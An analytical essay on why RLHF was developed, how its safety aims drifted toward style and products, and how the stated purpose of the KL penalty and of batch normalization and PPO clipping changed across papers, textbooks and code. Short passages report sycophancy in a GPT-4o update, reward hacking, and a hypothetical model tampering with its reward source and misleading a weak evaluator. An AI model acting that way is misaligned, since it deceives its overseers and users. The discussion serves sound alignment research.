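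Imitation was one alternative, but a person can't demonstrate how to move a body with many joints and an inhuman shape, even if they can easily tell a good backflip from a bad one. The paper therefore set out four aims: to solve tasks in which people can recognise the desired behaviour but not necessarily demonstrate it, let non-experts do the teaching, scale to large problems, and use little human feedback.

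The main practical obstacle was the time people would have to spend giving feedback, because reinforcement learning can take thousands of hours of experience. In the experiments, contractors read a task description of one or two sentences and spent three to five seconds on each comparison. At that speed, the 700 comparisons for a simulated robotics task take between 35 minutes and an hour. Teaching a simulated robot to do a backflip also took about an hour of feedback.

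Ziegler and colleagues moved from robots to text because they believed learning rewards for language was a key to making reinforcement learning "practical and safe for real-world tasks". People express complicated values in words, and an AI system may have to explain itself before a person can judge its work accurately. They also wanted to improve performance on language tasks that lacked good training data or a reliable automatic score.

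Stiennon and colleagues wrote that they were motivated partly by longer-term concerns about misaligned AI. A made-up fact in a summary is fairly harmless and easy to spot, but they expected the mistakes of more powerful systems to be subtler and more dangerous. In the same paper, they used "misalignment" for a much more familiar problem. Training a model to predict human-written summaries is not quite the same as training it to write good ones, since the usual loss does not distinguish inventing a fact from choosing the wrong synonym.

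By 2022 "aligned" had acquired a third meaning. Ouyang and colleagues used it for a model that acts as its user intends, which includes being helpful, honest and harmless. Their model, InstructGPT, made up information about half as often as GPT-3 on tasks where the answer had to come from a supplied text (21% against 41%). But they let it comply with harmful requests, and it wrote more toxic text than GPT-3 when told to be as biased as possible.

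Ouyang and colleagues kept the longer-term aim too. They called RLHF a building block for several proposals to align superhuman systems, while acknowledging that they were not directly facing the problems that only such systems would pose. Commercial usefulness was also one of their stated reasons for RLHF, even before ChatGPT existed. The reinforcement learning run for the largest InstructGPT took 60 petaflop/s-days of computation, about 1.6% of the 3,640 used for GPT-3, and it made the model more helpful to customers than a hundredfold increase in size. They considered this good for safety as well, because developers might not adopt an alignment method that was expensive or made models worse.

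### Style, character and products

Lambert agrees that RLHF began as a way to solve problems that are hard to specify, but the September 2026 edition of his textbook presents preference training as largely about style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. Suppose a user is panicking about a presentation the next day. A blunt answer would be to practise, get some sleep and stop overthinking it. A warmer answer would acknowledge the stress, then suggest one quick practice run and some rest. SFT teaches a model to answer such a message, and preference training teaches it which of the two answers people like better.

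The textbook also shows how two versions of the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model answered a question about what RLHF is. The version trained only with SFT wrote four paragraphs of prose. After preference training, the model gave similar information at greater length, with headings and numbered lists.

Lambert nevertheless rejects the view that RLHF is "just style". How an explanation is written affects what a reader learns from it, and preference training can also improve results in mathematics and coding. Lambert adds that RLHF would still be worth something to users if it only made models more fun to use. This defence is reasonable, but it has little to do with the 2017 paper's concern about misaligned objectives.

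According to Lambert, the motivation of aligning models with abstract notions of human preference "has drifted from the practical use" of making them more effective for users. The clearest example is character training, in which developers use the same methods to give a model a particular personality. Lambert expects companies to value RLHF more as a way to capture users' interest than as a safety measure, and notes that it can instil bad traits as easily as good ones. In April 2025 an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model so eager to agree that it praised a user who claimed to feel like both "god" and a "prophet". Lambert thinks alignment will again become a more prominent goal of RLHF as the consequences of such failures grow.

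Part of the original purpose survives in this account. Nobody can write a formula for a reassuring tone or a good backflip, so people still have to recognise what they want and choose it. The main change is that the account gives less emphasis to why this mattered for safety. But Lambert did not help write the early papers, and a textbook is better evidence of how the field uses a method than of whether its inventors changed their minds.

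### Christiano's defence

In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) set out the reasons for working on RLHF between 2017 and 2020 and said he still stood behind them. In his view, the simplest plausible way to align an AI system is for people to rate its actions by how much they expect to like the consequences, then train it to take the actions they rate highly. He expected two serious difficulties: people often can't tell what the consequences will be, and a system might behave well until it could do harm too quickly for anyone to correct.

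Researchers had proposed remedies for the first difficulty. In debate, two AI systems argue before a human judge. In amplification, a person answers a hard question with the help of AI assistants, and a model learns from the result. All such proposals depend on learning from expensive human judgements. Christiano writes that before 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought this was impractical even in its basic form, so they took little interest in its deeper problems. He worked on RLHF to show that the basic form was feasible and to encourage work on the deeper problems.

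Christiano says the known weaknesses of RLHF were part of the reason to build it. He argues that researchers learn more about a predicted failure from a working system than from speculation, and that few people will fund a solution to a problem nobody has yet observed. He also warns against treating all progress in RLHF as progress in alignment.

### Did it mainly speed up products?

The discussion under *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* began two months after ChatGPT's release. One critic argued that RLHF was roughly the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft. The critic estimated its effect at about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, then raised the figure by half after UBS analysts reported that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users.

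Christiano replied that the chat format and easy access mattered more, and that the public had not noticed how much models had improved since GPT-3. He thought a model trained only to imitate good conversations would have had a very similar effect. He cited as evidence the modest difference between two OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. Only text-davinci-003 had been trained using reinforcement learning with a reward model.

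That comparison is imperfect. As other commenters explained, OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 on the outputs that human reviewers rated highest, so both models had learned from human judgements of quality, and the underlying pretrained models may have differed too. The InstructGPT paper, which Christiano co-wrote, has a better comparison, in which labellers preferred InstructGPT to the supervised baseline about 73% of the time. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that imitation "works nearly as well", although a consistent preference doesn't necessarily mean a large difference in commercial value.

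The critic's best evidence about commercial value was Sydney, the chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in early 2023, which became notorious for aggressive replies. One commenter guessed that Microsoft had used the best available alternative to RLHF, which would mean that the alternative wasn't good enough to sell. Another thought that Microsoft had trained the model badly, since Sydney repeated itself in ways that other models without RLHF did not. The example doesn't settle how much RLHF contributed, but it shows a weakness in Christiano's argument, because a company deciding whether to release a chatbot may care more about its worst answers than its average ones.

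The two sides ended up closer than they started. Christiano accepted the $10 billion figure once the critic explained that it was a share of $200 to $500 billion in total AI investment. He guessed that withholding ChatGPT would have delayed advanced AI by 1 to 4 weeks, while the critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks. The critic attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF. Christiano guessed that all his work on RLHF and early language models had brought advanced AI forward by only a few days. All of these numbers are unmeasured estimates, but they are useful for locating the disagreement.

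Another commenter argued that safety researchers' work on RLHF either made no difference, because companies would have developed it anyway, or did harm by making AI more capable. Christiano answered that doing something earlier or differently can matter even if it would have happened eventually, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. This answers the dilemma as stated, and it means the case for RLHF depends on what researchers did with the extra time.

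Christiano had expected debate and similar methods to start working with fairly small versions of GPT-3, but they turned out to need models about a hundred times larger. He conceded that safety researchers could therefore have waited for others to develop RLHF and worked on something else in the meantime. He called this the most compelling argument against the RLHF work's impact.

### Did it hide problems?

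A model trained on human approval learns to avoid what looks bad, which can differ from what is bad. Critics worried that RLHF would remove visible symptoms of misalignment and give developers a false sense of security. Christiano replied that researchers can still study models trained without RLHF. He added that they can also deliberately train a model with a weak evaluator and have a stronger one check the results, to get realistic examples of a model misleading its evaluator.

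One commenter questioned how far such examples would apply to more capable systems. Suppose Alice trains an AI system that learns to tamper with the source of its reward. She then penalises it whenever a simple search finds that it could easily tamper again, and the tampering stops. Bob objects that a more capable system could gather harmless-looking knowledge and later combine it into a plan that the search would miss. Alice's experiment still shows how one evaluator fails and how to fix it, but revealing the failure requires a better evaluator, which may not exist for the most capable systems.

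Others argued that RLHF is less safe than imitation because a model that predicts ordinary text stays close to the world that produced the text, and RLHF pulls it away. They cited the loss of variety in trained models' responses. Christiano answered that most of the differences they described already appear after SFT, and that the loss of variety was "clearly true and intentional". Yet Stiennon and colleagues, whose team Christiano led, had wanted the KL penalty to preserve variety. The two statements are compatible if the aim was to lose only some variety, though none of the early papers specified how much.

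### What became of the 2017 aims

RLHF has met the aim of scaling to large problems, since the same basic method went from training simulated robots to training general-purpose assistants in about five years.

The record on tasks that people can recognise but not demonstrate is more mixed. The backflip remains a clearer example of such a task than most that came later. Labellers preferred summaries from Stiennon and colleagues' largest model to human-written ones about 65% of the time, even after a correction for length. But the human summaries came from the Reddit users who had written the posts, so the model did better than casual writers at a task people can do. Contractors also wrote example responses for InstructGPT, so its tasks were largely ones that people could demonstrate.

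Having non-experts teach models proved difficult. When Ziegler and colleagues' labellers chose the best of four summaries of Reddit posts, they agreed with the researchers only 46% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time. In response, Stiennon and colleagues gave their labellers detailed instructions, regular feedback and a shared chat room. Lambert describes an industry of labelling companies that book specialists in mathematics and coding weeks ahead. Ordinary users still contribute when a chatbot shows them two answers and asks which is better, but AI companies might use those choices only for evaluation.

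Human feedback is no longer cheap in absolute terms. The hour of comparisons used in 2017 grew to 60,000 comparisons for summarization in 2019, and Lambert puts the price of a smaller data contract today at about $500,000. Many teams save money by having AI models make the comparisons. This serves the 2017 paper's goal of needing less human feedback, but people no longer directly teach the model what they want.

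The broader hope of communicating our actual objectives is the hardest to assess, because the usual evidence is more human ratings. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT answered that there was no way to predict it accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that labellers, told to reward humility, had also been rewarding needless hedging. People can easily spot that mistake. Researchers at OpenAI made a start on harder cases in 2021 by training models to summarize whole books, which people can't easily check, but the success of chatbots is weak evidence that the method works when evaluators can't recognise a good answer.

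Those harder cases are becoming more practical. *Alignment is not solved*, a post on the blog of Jan Leike, a co-author of both the 2017 and InstructGPT papers, describes how Anthropic's Claude took on more alignment research during 2025. By the end of the year it was writing almost all of the research code, doing most of the transcript reading, and running audits for misaligned behaviour. According to the post, a human-level automated alignment researcher is now fairly close. People would have to decide whether to trust such a system's findings, which is difficult because a flawed safety audit is much harder to recognise than a failed backflip.

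## How papers, textbooks and code pass on some reasons and drop others

Researchers seldom announced these changes of purpose. Many users probably learn what a method is for from a paper's background section, a textbook or the settings of a software library. Any of these can give one reason and omit another. The KL penalty is the easiest method to trace, because almost every account of preference training has to justify it in a sentence or two.

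### Six restatements

Ziegler and colleagues wanted the penalty to keep the output varied, the scores reliable and the text coherent. Six later sources give an idea of which of these purposes writers kept mentioning.

Three of the six are research papers on other subjects. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) tested whether an AI model could supply the comparisons that people usually make. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) is about saving memory by training only a small set of added weights. In *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, Dorka (2024) trained a reward model to predict a spread of scores instead of a single number. The other three are books: Lambert's textbook, Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), and Zhao's monograph on deep learning theory, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026).

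| Source | Purpose given for the penalty | Variety | Reliable scores | Coherent text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Helps prevent reward hacking | No | Implied | As a symptom |
| *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | Keeps responses like those the reward model knows, which prevents reward hacking | No | Yes | As a symptom |
| Dorka | Prevents reward hacking | No | Implied | As a symptom |
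| Bista | Stops the policy from drifting away from its earlier language training and exploiting the reward model | No | Implied | Partly |
| Zhao | Keeps the policy where the reward model was trained and language quality is reasonable, and limits its movement | In passing | Yes | Yes |
| Lambert (overview of training) | Limits drift and overoptimization | No | Implied | No |

"Implied" means the source warns about exploiting the reward model but does not mention the range of text on which the model's scores are reliable. "As a symptom" means the source mentions gibberish or unnatural language only as a result of reward hacking. Ziegler and colleagues treated coherence as a separate purpose.

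All six sources keep the concern about the reward model, but none gives variety as a separate purpose. Zhao comes closest, warning that without the penalty a policy can "collapse onto narrow, high-scoring responses". But Zhao describes this collapse as a way of exploiting the reward model's errors, whereas on the Bayesian reading a policy would collapse even with a perfect reward.

The wording also became more confident. Lee and colleagues call the penalty optional and say it "helps prevent" the policy from drifting into highly rewarded but poor language. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* has almost the same sentence without "helps". It also restores a reason that Lee and colleagues had left implicit, namely that the reward model should score only familiar kinds of text, so a restatement can add to the earlier version as well as shorten it.

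Lee and colleagues had some reason for their caution, because even with the penalty at β = 0.05, their trained models often ended summaries with stray full stops or spaces, which they thought might be reward hacking. They used a program to remove these symbols before people judged the summaries. They also saved several versions of each model during training and chose among them using an AI judge and a dozen examples read by hand. This is a form of early stopping, so they had protection besides the penalty.

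These six sources are enough to establish that the narrowing continued after 2022, but not how common it is. The sample is small and not random, and the two papers with nearly identical sentences share three authors.

### What studies of citation add

In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (2009), the neurologist Steven Greenberg traced how citation strengthened a medical claim. The claim was that beta amyloid, a protein best known from Alzheimer's disease, damages the muscles of people with inclusion body myositis, a muscle-wasting disease. Greenberg mapped 675 citations among 242 papers that discussed the claim. In the early laboratory evidence, four papers supported the claim and six weakened or contradicted it, but the four received 94% of the 214 citations to this evidence. Reviews and other papers without new data then multiplied the apparent support, and some authors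 cited hypotheses as facts.

The change from "helps prevent" to "prevents" is a small example of the same thing. Lee and colleagues, Dorka and the memory-saving paper all state the penalty's purpose in a background section, where papers describe a standard method before presenting their own. Dorka cites no source for that purpose. The other two cite work on reward hacking from 2016, before anyone had applied the penalty to language models trained on human preferences, so the cited work explains the problem but can't show that the penalty solves it.

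But the comparison with Greenberg's case has limits. Greenberg studied a whole network of papers and could show that authors had passed over contrary evidence. Six sources are too few to show that. The claim about the penalty also has better support than the claim about muscle, since Gao and colleagues' experiment partly backs it. And a purpose depends partly on intention. If Dorka adds the penalty only to prevent reward hacking, then it is accurate to give that as Dorka's purpose, even though Ziegler and colleagues had others. Only the further claim that the penalty achieves this purpose can be wrong in the way that a claim about muscle can.

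The sociologist Robert Merton described a different process, which he called "obliteration by incorporation". When an idea becomes common knowledge, people stop citing its source, and eventually many no longer know what the source was. Merton also noticed that people often credit an idea to the later writer they learned it from.

Lee and colleagues list Ziegler and colleagues' paper in their bibliography, but they attribute the three-stage recipe to Stiennon and colleagues and to Ouyang and colleagues. Their citations for the penalty itself are the 2015 paper on G-learning, one of the methods that Jaques and colleagues adapted, and a 2019 paper on the general theory. A reader who wants to know what the penalty is for will find different answers depending on which citation they follow. Ouyang and colleagues give fewer purposes than Stiennon and colleagues, and the G-learning paper gives one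 that has little to do with language models.

Losing track of the source is mostly harmless for an established result. Merton called this process "obliteration by incorporation", and it is even a sign of the result's success. People can use calculus without reading Newton. A reason for using a method depends more on its source, because the original paper also describes the conditions under which the reason applied.

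### The penalty as a trust region

Bista and Zhao both compare the penalty to the limit that TRPO and PPO place on each update. Bista calls the penalty "the trust region of RLHF". Zhao says it has a statistical role, keeping the policy near the reward model's training data, and an algorithmic role, acting as "a trust-region penalty".

TRPO's trust region moves with the policy, whereas the KL penalty usually measures distance from a fixed reference model. Comparing the penalty to a trust region is useful for explaining that the reward model can be trusted only near the reference model, which restates one of Ziegler and colleagues' purposes for the penalty. But the comparison is misleading if it suggests that the penalty serves the same purpose as PPO's limit on policy updates.

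The penalty and PPO's limit can operate separately. Ziegler and colleagues' gibberish-writing models had the limit but no penalty. Lee and colleagues used the penalty without the limit because they trained with REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm that does not clip its updates.

The same confusion has also occurred in reverse. An earlier copy of Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the guide to a widely used training library, described clipping as a way to keep updates from moving too far from "the reference policy". The formula beside it compares the new policy with the previous one, and the reference model appears only in the separate KL term. A reader who relied on this description could reasonably think that clipping already keeps the policy close to its starting point, and that removing the KL penalty would do little harm.

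### Defaults in code

As Pan noted, TRL sets the KL penalty's strength to zero by default. The reason, according to Hugging Face's current documentation, is that several studies found the KL term "not essential for training with GRPO", and that leaving it out has become common practice.

The default KL coefficient in TRL's GRPO trainer used to be 0.04, according to a user in the forum thread *Huggingface trl GRPO loss is always zero*. Hugging Face had changed it to zero by version 0.22.1. The studies the developers cite for the change date from 2025, so it probably came after they were published.

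Other libraries give users different settings and explanations. The table also covers Unsloth's *Advanced RL Documentation*, verl's *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)* and the source code of EasyDeL, a smaller library.

| Library | Default strength for GRPO | What the developers tell users |
|---|---|---|
| TRL | 0 | Studies found the penalty inessential |
| Unsloth | 0 | Without it, training is faster and needs less memory |
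| verl | Off, or 0.001 once switched on | Switch it on for GRPO |
| EasyDeL | 0.04 | "The beta parameter for GRPO" |

None of these explanations mentions reward hacking, variety or coherent text. Unsloth's explanation is the one Rastogi and colleagues gave when their two models would not fit in memory. EasyDeL's identifies the setting but gives no reason to raise or lower it. A user who moved from EasyDeL to verl and followed the instructions would weaken the penalty by a factor of 40, and neither explanation would help them decide whether that was wise.

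Hugging Face gives the best explanation of the four, but readers could easily miss that it cites *Open-Reasoner-Zero* and *DAPO* for different purposes. The developers cite *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, a project that trained base models (models with no post-training) by reinforcement learning, as an example of the evidence, and *DAPO* only as an example of the practice. *DAPO* removes the penalty but does not measure the effect of removing it, so it does not count as evidence.

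The default also applies well beyond the conditions in which researchers tested it. They tested it on base models, which have no trained way of responding to lose, and on mathematics problems, whose answers a program can check. The quick-start example in the TRL guide instead takes a small model that already follows instructions and trains it on general prompts, with a dummy reward for using many different letters. A policy could get the maximum reward by writing out the alphabet. Hugging Face includes the reward only as a demonstration, but like the rewards in Ziegler and colleagues' style tasks, where coherence depended on the penalty, it does not ensure coherent text.

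Defaults can also combine in ways that nobody chose. By default, Unsloth updates the policy only once on each batch of responses. PPO-style clipping then has no effect, because the policy has not yet moved away from the version that generated the responses. A user who also keeps the default of no KL penalty trains with neither that penalty nor an active limit on each step. The learning rate and the length of the run are then the main limits on how far the policy moves.

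Even when the penalty is on, it may differ from the one in the original paper. As the forum user pointed out, DeepSeek's version of GRPO periodically replaces the reference model with the current policy, which resets the distance between them to zero. In the training run under discussion, the distance rose from about 0.0004 to 0.0006 without a reset. EasyDeL supports these resets but turns them off by default. This matters if the penalty is meant to preserve the model's initial knowledge, because each reset allows the policy to move farther from the starting model.

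Some explanations are in places where few readers of papers would look. Hugging Face publishes sample settings for GSPO, a variant of GRPO that works with whole responses instead of single tokens. It turns the penalty off in these settings and cites a comment on a proposed code change as its source.

### Reasons that outlast their conditions

A method can also lose its original reason when the training set-up around it changes, even if the wording stays the same. For example, Lee and colleagues worried that a reward model becomes "stale" because it learns from the starting policy's responses, and the policy's later responses resemble them less and less. In a variant called direct RLAIF, they replaced the trained reward model with a general-purpose language model that rated each response from 1 to 10. People preferred summaries from direct RLAIF 60% of the time over summaries from a version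 that used a reward model trained on the same language model's judgements.

The rest of the training was similar, apparently including the KL penalty. But the new scorer had not learned from the starting policy's responses, so staying near that policy no longer kept the text within the scorer's training data. The penalty could still help against reward hacking, since a language model can also overrate bad answers, but the reason based on the reward model's training data no longer applied.

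Bista's chapter on reasoning models also keeps the KL penalty, although many of the chapter's rewards come from programs that check answers instead of a reward model. The sample code for GRPO sets the penalty's strength to 0.01. The chapter's table of common failures lists KL among the things to inspect when training is unstable, which is a different concern from exploiting a reward model.

The code has a more serious problem, which Shah and colleagues had found in a common version of the penalty. It adds this term to the loss for each token:

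0.01 × ( log π − log π₀ )

where π is the policy's probability for the token and π₀ is the reference model's. Training adjusts the policy's weights according to how the loss changes when those weights change. The reference model is frozen, so log π₀ is a constant and has no effect on the adjustment. If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.2 and the reference model gives it 0.01, the term is about 0.030. If the reference model gives it 0.1, the term is about 0.007. The update is identical in both cases, and it would be identical with any other reference model. The term therefore can't pull the policy towards its starting point.

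The same expression works when subtracted from the reward, as in InstructGPT, because its value then determines how strongly training reinforces a response, so the reference model's probability matters. Bista offers the listings as teaching sketches, not finished software. But a student who ran this one would see a measured KL divergence and a penalty strength of 0.01, and would have no obvious reason to suspect that the penalty did nothing.

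### Old tools and new problems

When a problem becomes prominent, researchers often look through existing methods for ones that might help, then describe them as ways to address it. This is how reward model ensembles came to be described as a defence against reward hacking, and the KL penalty as a way to reduce forgetting.

Zhao's monograph does something similar with distribution shift, where a trained policy writes responses unlike those in the comparison data. It lists the KL penalty, the reference terms in methods such as DPO, repeated data collection and adversarial evaluation as "attempts to control this moving-target problem".

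The description is historically accurate for some of these methods and doubtful for others. Ziegler and colleagues used both the penalty and repeated data collection to control the shift, but DPO's reference term came from rearranging a formula. Adversarial evaluation, in which testers try to provoke bad responses, can reveal a shift but doesn't control it unless someone acts on the results.

A method for saving memory can also come to be seen as a way to prevent overfitting. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* recommends training a small set of added weights because this cuts peak memory use by up to 50% for reward models and 27% for reinforcement learning. Its discussion of related work also lists "parameter reduction", alongside early stopping, as a remedy for overfitting the reward function. This is plausible, since a policy with fewer adjustable weights may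 have fewer ways to exploit a reward, but the memory savings are not evidence for it.

An old tool can have a legitimate new use. Aspirin was a painkiller long before doctors prescribed it to prevent heart attacks, and they ran trials for that use. A new purpose for a training method can enter the literature through a sentence in a list, without similar testing.

### How to trace a method's reason

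Anyone who wants to know why a method is in their own training recipe can trace its reason in five steps.

1. Find the first paper and copy out every reason it gives, with the conditions attached to each. If the authors borrowed the method from another field, read that source too. For the KL penalty, this means going back past Ziegler and colleagues to Jaques and colleagues.
2. Look for ablations, both in the first paper and in later ones, and note which outcomes the researchers measured. A mathematics score is no evidence about variety.
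3. Read the restatements that later authors cite most. Compare their reasons with the original list, check whether words such as "helps" have disappeared, and follow the citations to see whether they support the reason or only define the problem.
4. Check the code. Find the default value, when it changed and what the developers said at the time, including in comments on the proposed change. Then read the lines that compute the loss, because a setting with the right name may not do what the paper describes.
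5. Compare the original conditions with current use. The source of the reward, the model that training starts from and the algorithm can each remove an old reason or create a new one.

The search for a reason sometimes ends at a default that nobody explained. It is then better to record the reason as unknown than to supply a plausible one, which the next reader might copy.

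## Testing a stated reason, and whether it matters if the reason is wrong

Authors can be sincere about why they used a method and still be wrong about why it works. Researchers have tested the stated reason for two methods from elsewhere in machine learning. One is batch normalization, which speeds up the training of neural networks. Its inventors said it did this by reducing a problem they named internal covariate shift. The other is PPO, the algorithm used to train InstructGPT. Many people credited its advantage over TRPO to clipping. Both methods work well, but the experiments cast doubt on both explanations.

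### Batch normalization and internal covariate shift

A neural network passes data through a series of layers, and training adjusts all of them at once. The distribution of a layer's inputs therefore keeps changing as the layers before it change. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, called this "internal covariate shift" and argued that it slows training because each layer has to keep readjusting.

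Their remedy standardizes each internal value x over the current batch of examples:

standardized x = (x − batch mean) / √(batch variance)

The network then multiplies each standardized value by one learned number and adds another, so it can restore the original scale if that helps. Suppose x is 2, 4, 6 and 8 for the four examples in a batch. The mean and variance are both 5, so the standardized values are about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. If changes in the earlier layers add 10 to all four, the standardized values stay the same.

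With batch normalization, an image classifier reached the same accuracy as before in a fourteenth of the training steps. Ioffe and Szegedy also wrote that developers could use higher learning rates (larger adjustments at each step), take less care over the starting weights, and rely less on other protections against overfitting. But the paper's subtitle mentioned reducing covariate shift, and that became the usual explanation for why the method worked.

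In *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018) tested the claim that batch normalization helps training by reducing shifts in the inputs to each layer. They trained three versions of an image classifier: one without batch normalization, one with it, and one with random noise added after each normalization layer. The noise's mean and variance changed at every training step, so the inputs to the following layers kept shifting. The noisy version still trained almost as well as the ordinary normalized one and much better than the one without normalization, even though its internal values were the least stable of the three.

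The same noise stopped the unnormalized network from training at all. A defender of the original explanation could reasonably say this suggests that batch normalization helps a network tolerate shifting inputs, perhaps because each normalization layer corrects for the noise from the one before. But tolerating a shift is different from reducing it, and this reading doesn't explain why batch normalization helps so much when nobody adds noise.

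Santurkar and colleagues then tried a broader definition of the shift. They calculated how training would adjust a layer, updated all the earlier layers, and calculated the adjustment again. If batch normalization reduced the shift, the two adjustments should have been more alike with it than without it, but they were about as different or more so. In a simplified 25-layer network, the unnormalized version had almost no shift by this measure, while the normalized version trained far better even though its two adjustments were almost unrelated.

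### The smoothness explanation

Santurkar and colleagues proposed that batch normalization works by making the loss surface smoother. The loss measures a network's error, and is like the height of a landscape where each position is a setting of the weights. Training repeatedly measures the slope and steps downhill. On a smooth surface the slope changes gradually, so the measured slope stays accurate over a longer step. Santurkar and colleagues measured how much the slope changed along the direction of a step, and early in training the results for networks with and without batch normalization differed by a factor of close to 100.

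They also proved a limit on the slope with respect to one layer's outputs:

(slope with normalization)² ≤ (γ² / σ²) × [ (slope without)² − two terms that are never negative ]

γ is the learned multiplier and σ is the standard deviation of the layer's outputs over the batch. If γ is no larger than σ, normalization can't make the surface steeper in this sense. If γ is much larger, the limit allows a steeper surface than before. The result therefore depends on σ being fairly large, which they report it usually is.

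The new explanation has had its own difficulties. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) reports that batch normalization does not make the surface smoother along the path that training takes. A simple case explains the measurement. Suppose that the loss is ½aw², where w is a single weight and a is the curvature. The slope is aw, so a step with learning rate η gives

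new w = w − ηaw = (1 − ηa) × w

The weight w moves towards the minimum if the curvature a is below 2/η, and swings further from it with each step if a is above 2/η. With a learning rate η of 0.1, the threshold is 20. Each step multiplies w by −0.9 at a curvature of 19 and by −1.1 at a curvature of 21.

In real networks, the curvature tended to rise during training to about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and then stay there, with or without batch normalization. Santurkar and colleagues had used a learning rate of 0.1 in one of their main experiments, which makes 2/η equal to 20, and their graph hovers around 20 for both networks. In another experiment, they had measured smoothness over a distance 30 times as long as the training steps. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* found no difference in smoothness between networks with and without batch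 normalization at the actual step length.

The normalized network still trained faster at every learning rate in the comparison, so smoothness along the path can't explain the faster training. The surface may well be smoother over longer distances, which would help explain why normalized networks can take larger steps. Most of these experiments used a small dataset and calculated each step from all of it, whereas ordinary training uses small random batches.

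Allowing larger learning rates isn't always the main benefit of batch normalization either. *Batch Normalization Biases Residual Blocks Towards the Identity Function in Deep Networks* (2020) compared networks with and without normalization at many batch sizes. With small batches, the best learning rates were similar for all the networks and far below the largest that the normalized ones could have used. *Understanding Batch Normalization* (2018) attributes batch normalization's benefit to preventing runaway growth in internal values, and *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) attributes it to separating a weight vector's length from its direction.

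Ioffe and Szegedy also conjectured that batch normalization would keep the training signal at a steady size as it passes back through the layers. *A Mean Field Theory of Batch Normalization* (2019) proves that in fully connected networks at the start of training, the signal instead grows explosively.

Textbooks vary in how much of this they include. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still describes later layers as "constantly chasing a moving target". *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) calls the shift and smoothness explanations complementary and says that smoothness is easier to test. It is easier to test, but that makes the mixed results of those tests more important.

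### What clipping contributes to PPO

PPO and TRPO both limit how far a policy moves in each round of training. Schulman and colleagues supported PPO's clipping with a robotics experiment in which training without a limit did far worse than clipping. However, they tuned the clipping threshold and kept the other settings the same in every version. The average score without a limit was negative because of one task, a simulated running cheetah, on which training did worse than random behaviour.

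In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found nine details in the standard PPO code that the PPO paper had barely described or had left out. For example, the code divided rewards by a running measure of their spread, used a special scheme to set the starting weights and sometimes lowered the learning rate during training. None of these has anything to do with clipping, and most would work equally well in TRPO.

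The researchers therefore trained each algorithm with and without the details, and also trained a version of PPO with the details but no clipping. The tasks were to move a simulated two-legged walker, a simulated one-legged hopper and a simulated humanoid. Each average reward in the table comes from at least 80 training runs.

| Version | Limit on each update | Code details | Walker | Hopper | Humanoid |
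|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Clipping | Yes | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO, minimal | Clipping | No | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO | KL divergence | No | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| TRPO with PPO's details | KL divergence | Yes | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| PPO without clipping | None | Yes | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |

Standard PPO beat standard TRPO by 501 points on the walker and 470 on the hopper. Adding PPO's implementation details to TRPO closed 423 points of the gap on the hopper, but only 259 on the walker, leaving a difference of 242. On the humanoid, TRPO with the details beat PPO by 224 points. Engstrom and colleagues concluded that the details explained most of PPO's improvement over TRPO, and that the choice of algorithm did not seem to have a significant effect once the details were the same. The second conclusion goes a little far, because the remaining differences on the walker and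 the humanoid are well outside the margins of error.

The last row is harder to interpret. PPO without clipping did about as well as ordinary PPO on the humanoid, slightly worse on the hopper and clearly worse on the walker. However, the researchers had searched for the best combination of code details for this version, while ordinary PPO used the standard combination. The search led to learning rates between four and eight times lower than ordinary PPO's. A lower learning rate also keeps each update small, so the result counts against the idea that clipping is necessary but is compatible with the broader idea that updates need a limit.

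Clipping also limits policy changes less strictly than many descriptions suggest. At the start of each round, the new policy is identical to the old one, so clipping doesn't affect the first step. If that step raises an action's probability from 0.10 to 0.15 when the limit is 0.12, clipping removes the incentive to raise it further but doesn't bring it back down. In Engstrom and colleagues' runs, the largest changes in probability regularly exceeded the limit, although the average KL divergence between successive policies stayed small.

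*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) states, in a model answer to a question about PPO, that each update changes the policy "by at most ±20%". That figure, like the ceiling *DAPO* calculated for rare tokens, is the point where the incentive for further change ends, not a strict maximum.

The large study *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020) compared PPO's clipped objective with several others, using the best settings for each. PPO did best on the two hardest tasks and was among the best on the other three, and the study recommends it. The comparison didn't include TRPO, so the results don't directly conflict. Clipping can be a good choice among the available objectives even if it wasn't the main reason PPO beat TRPO.

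### Three tests for a stated reason

These experiments suggest three ways to test a stated reason, and work on language models provides further examples of each.

The most familiar test is to remove the method and see whether the particular failure its authors predicted appears. Networks without batch normalization train more slowly, as Ioffe and Szegedy predicted, but the shift that was supposed to slow them down is no worse. A researcher who recorded only training speed would have thought the result confirmed the stated reason.

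The meaning of the result also depends on whether the researcher retunes the remaining settings. Removing clipping from PPO and changing nothing else shows how much those settings depend on clipping. If the researcher also retunes them, the experiment tests whether anything else could replace it. A developer deciding whether to delete one line from a working recipe needs only the first experiment, but someone who wants to know why the recipe works needs both.

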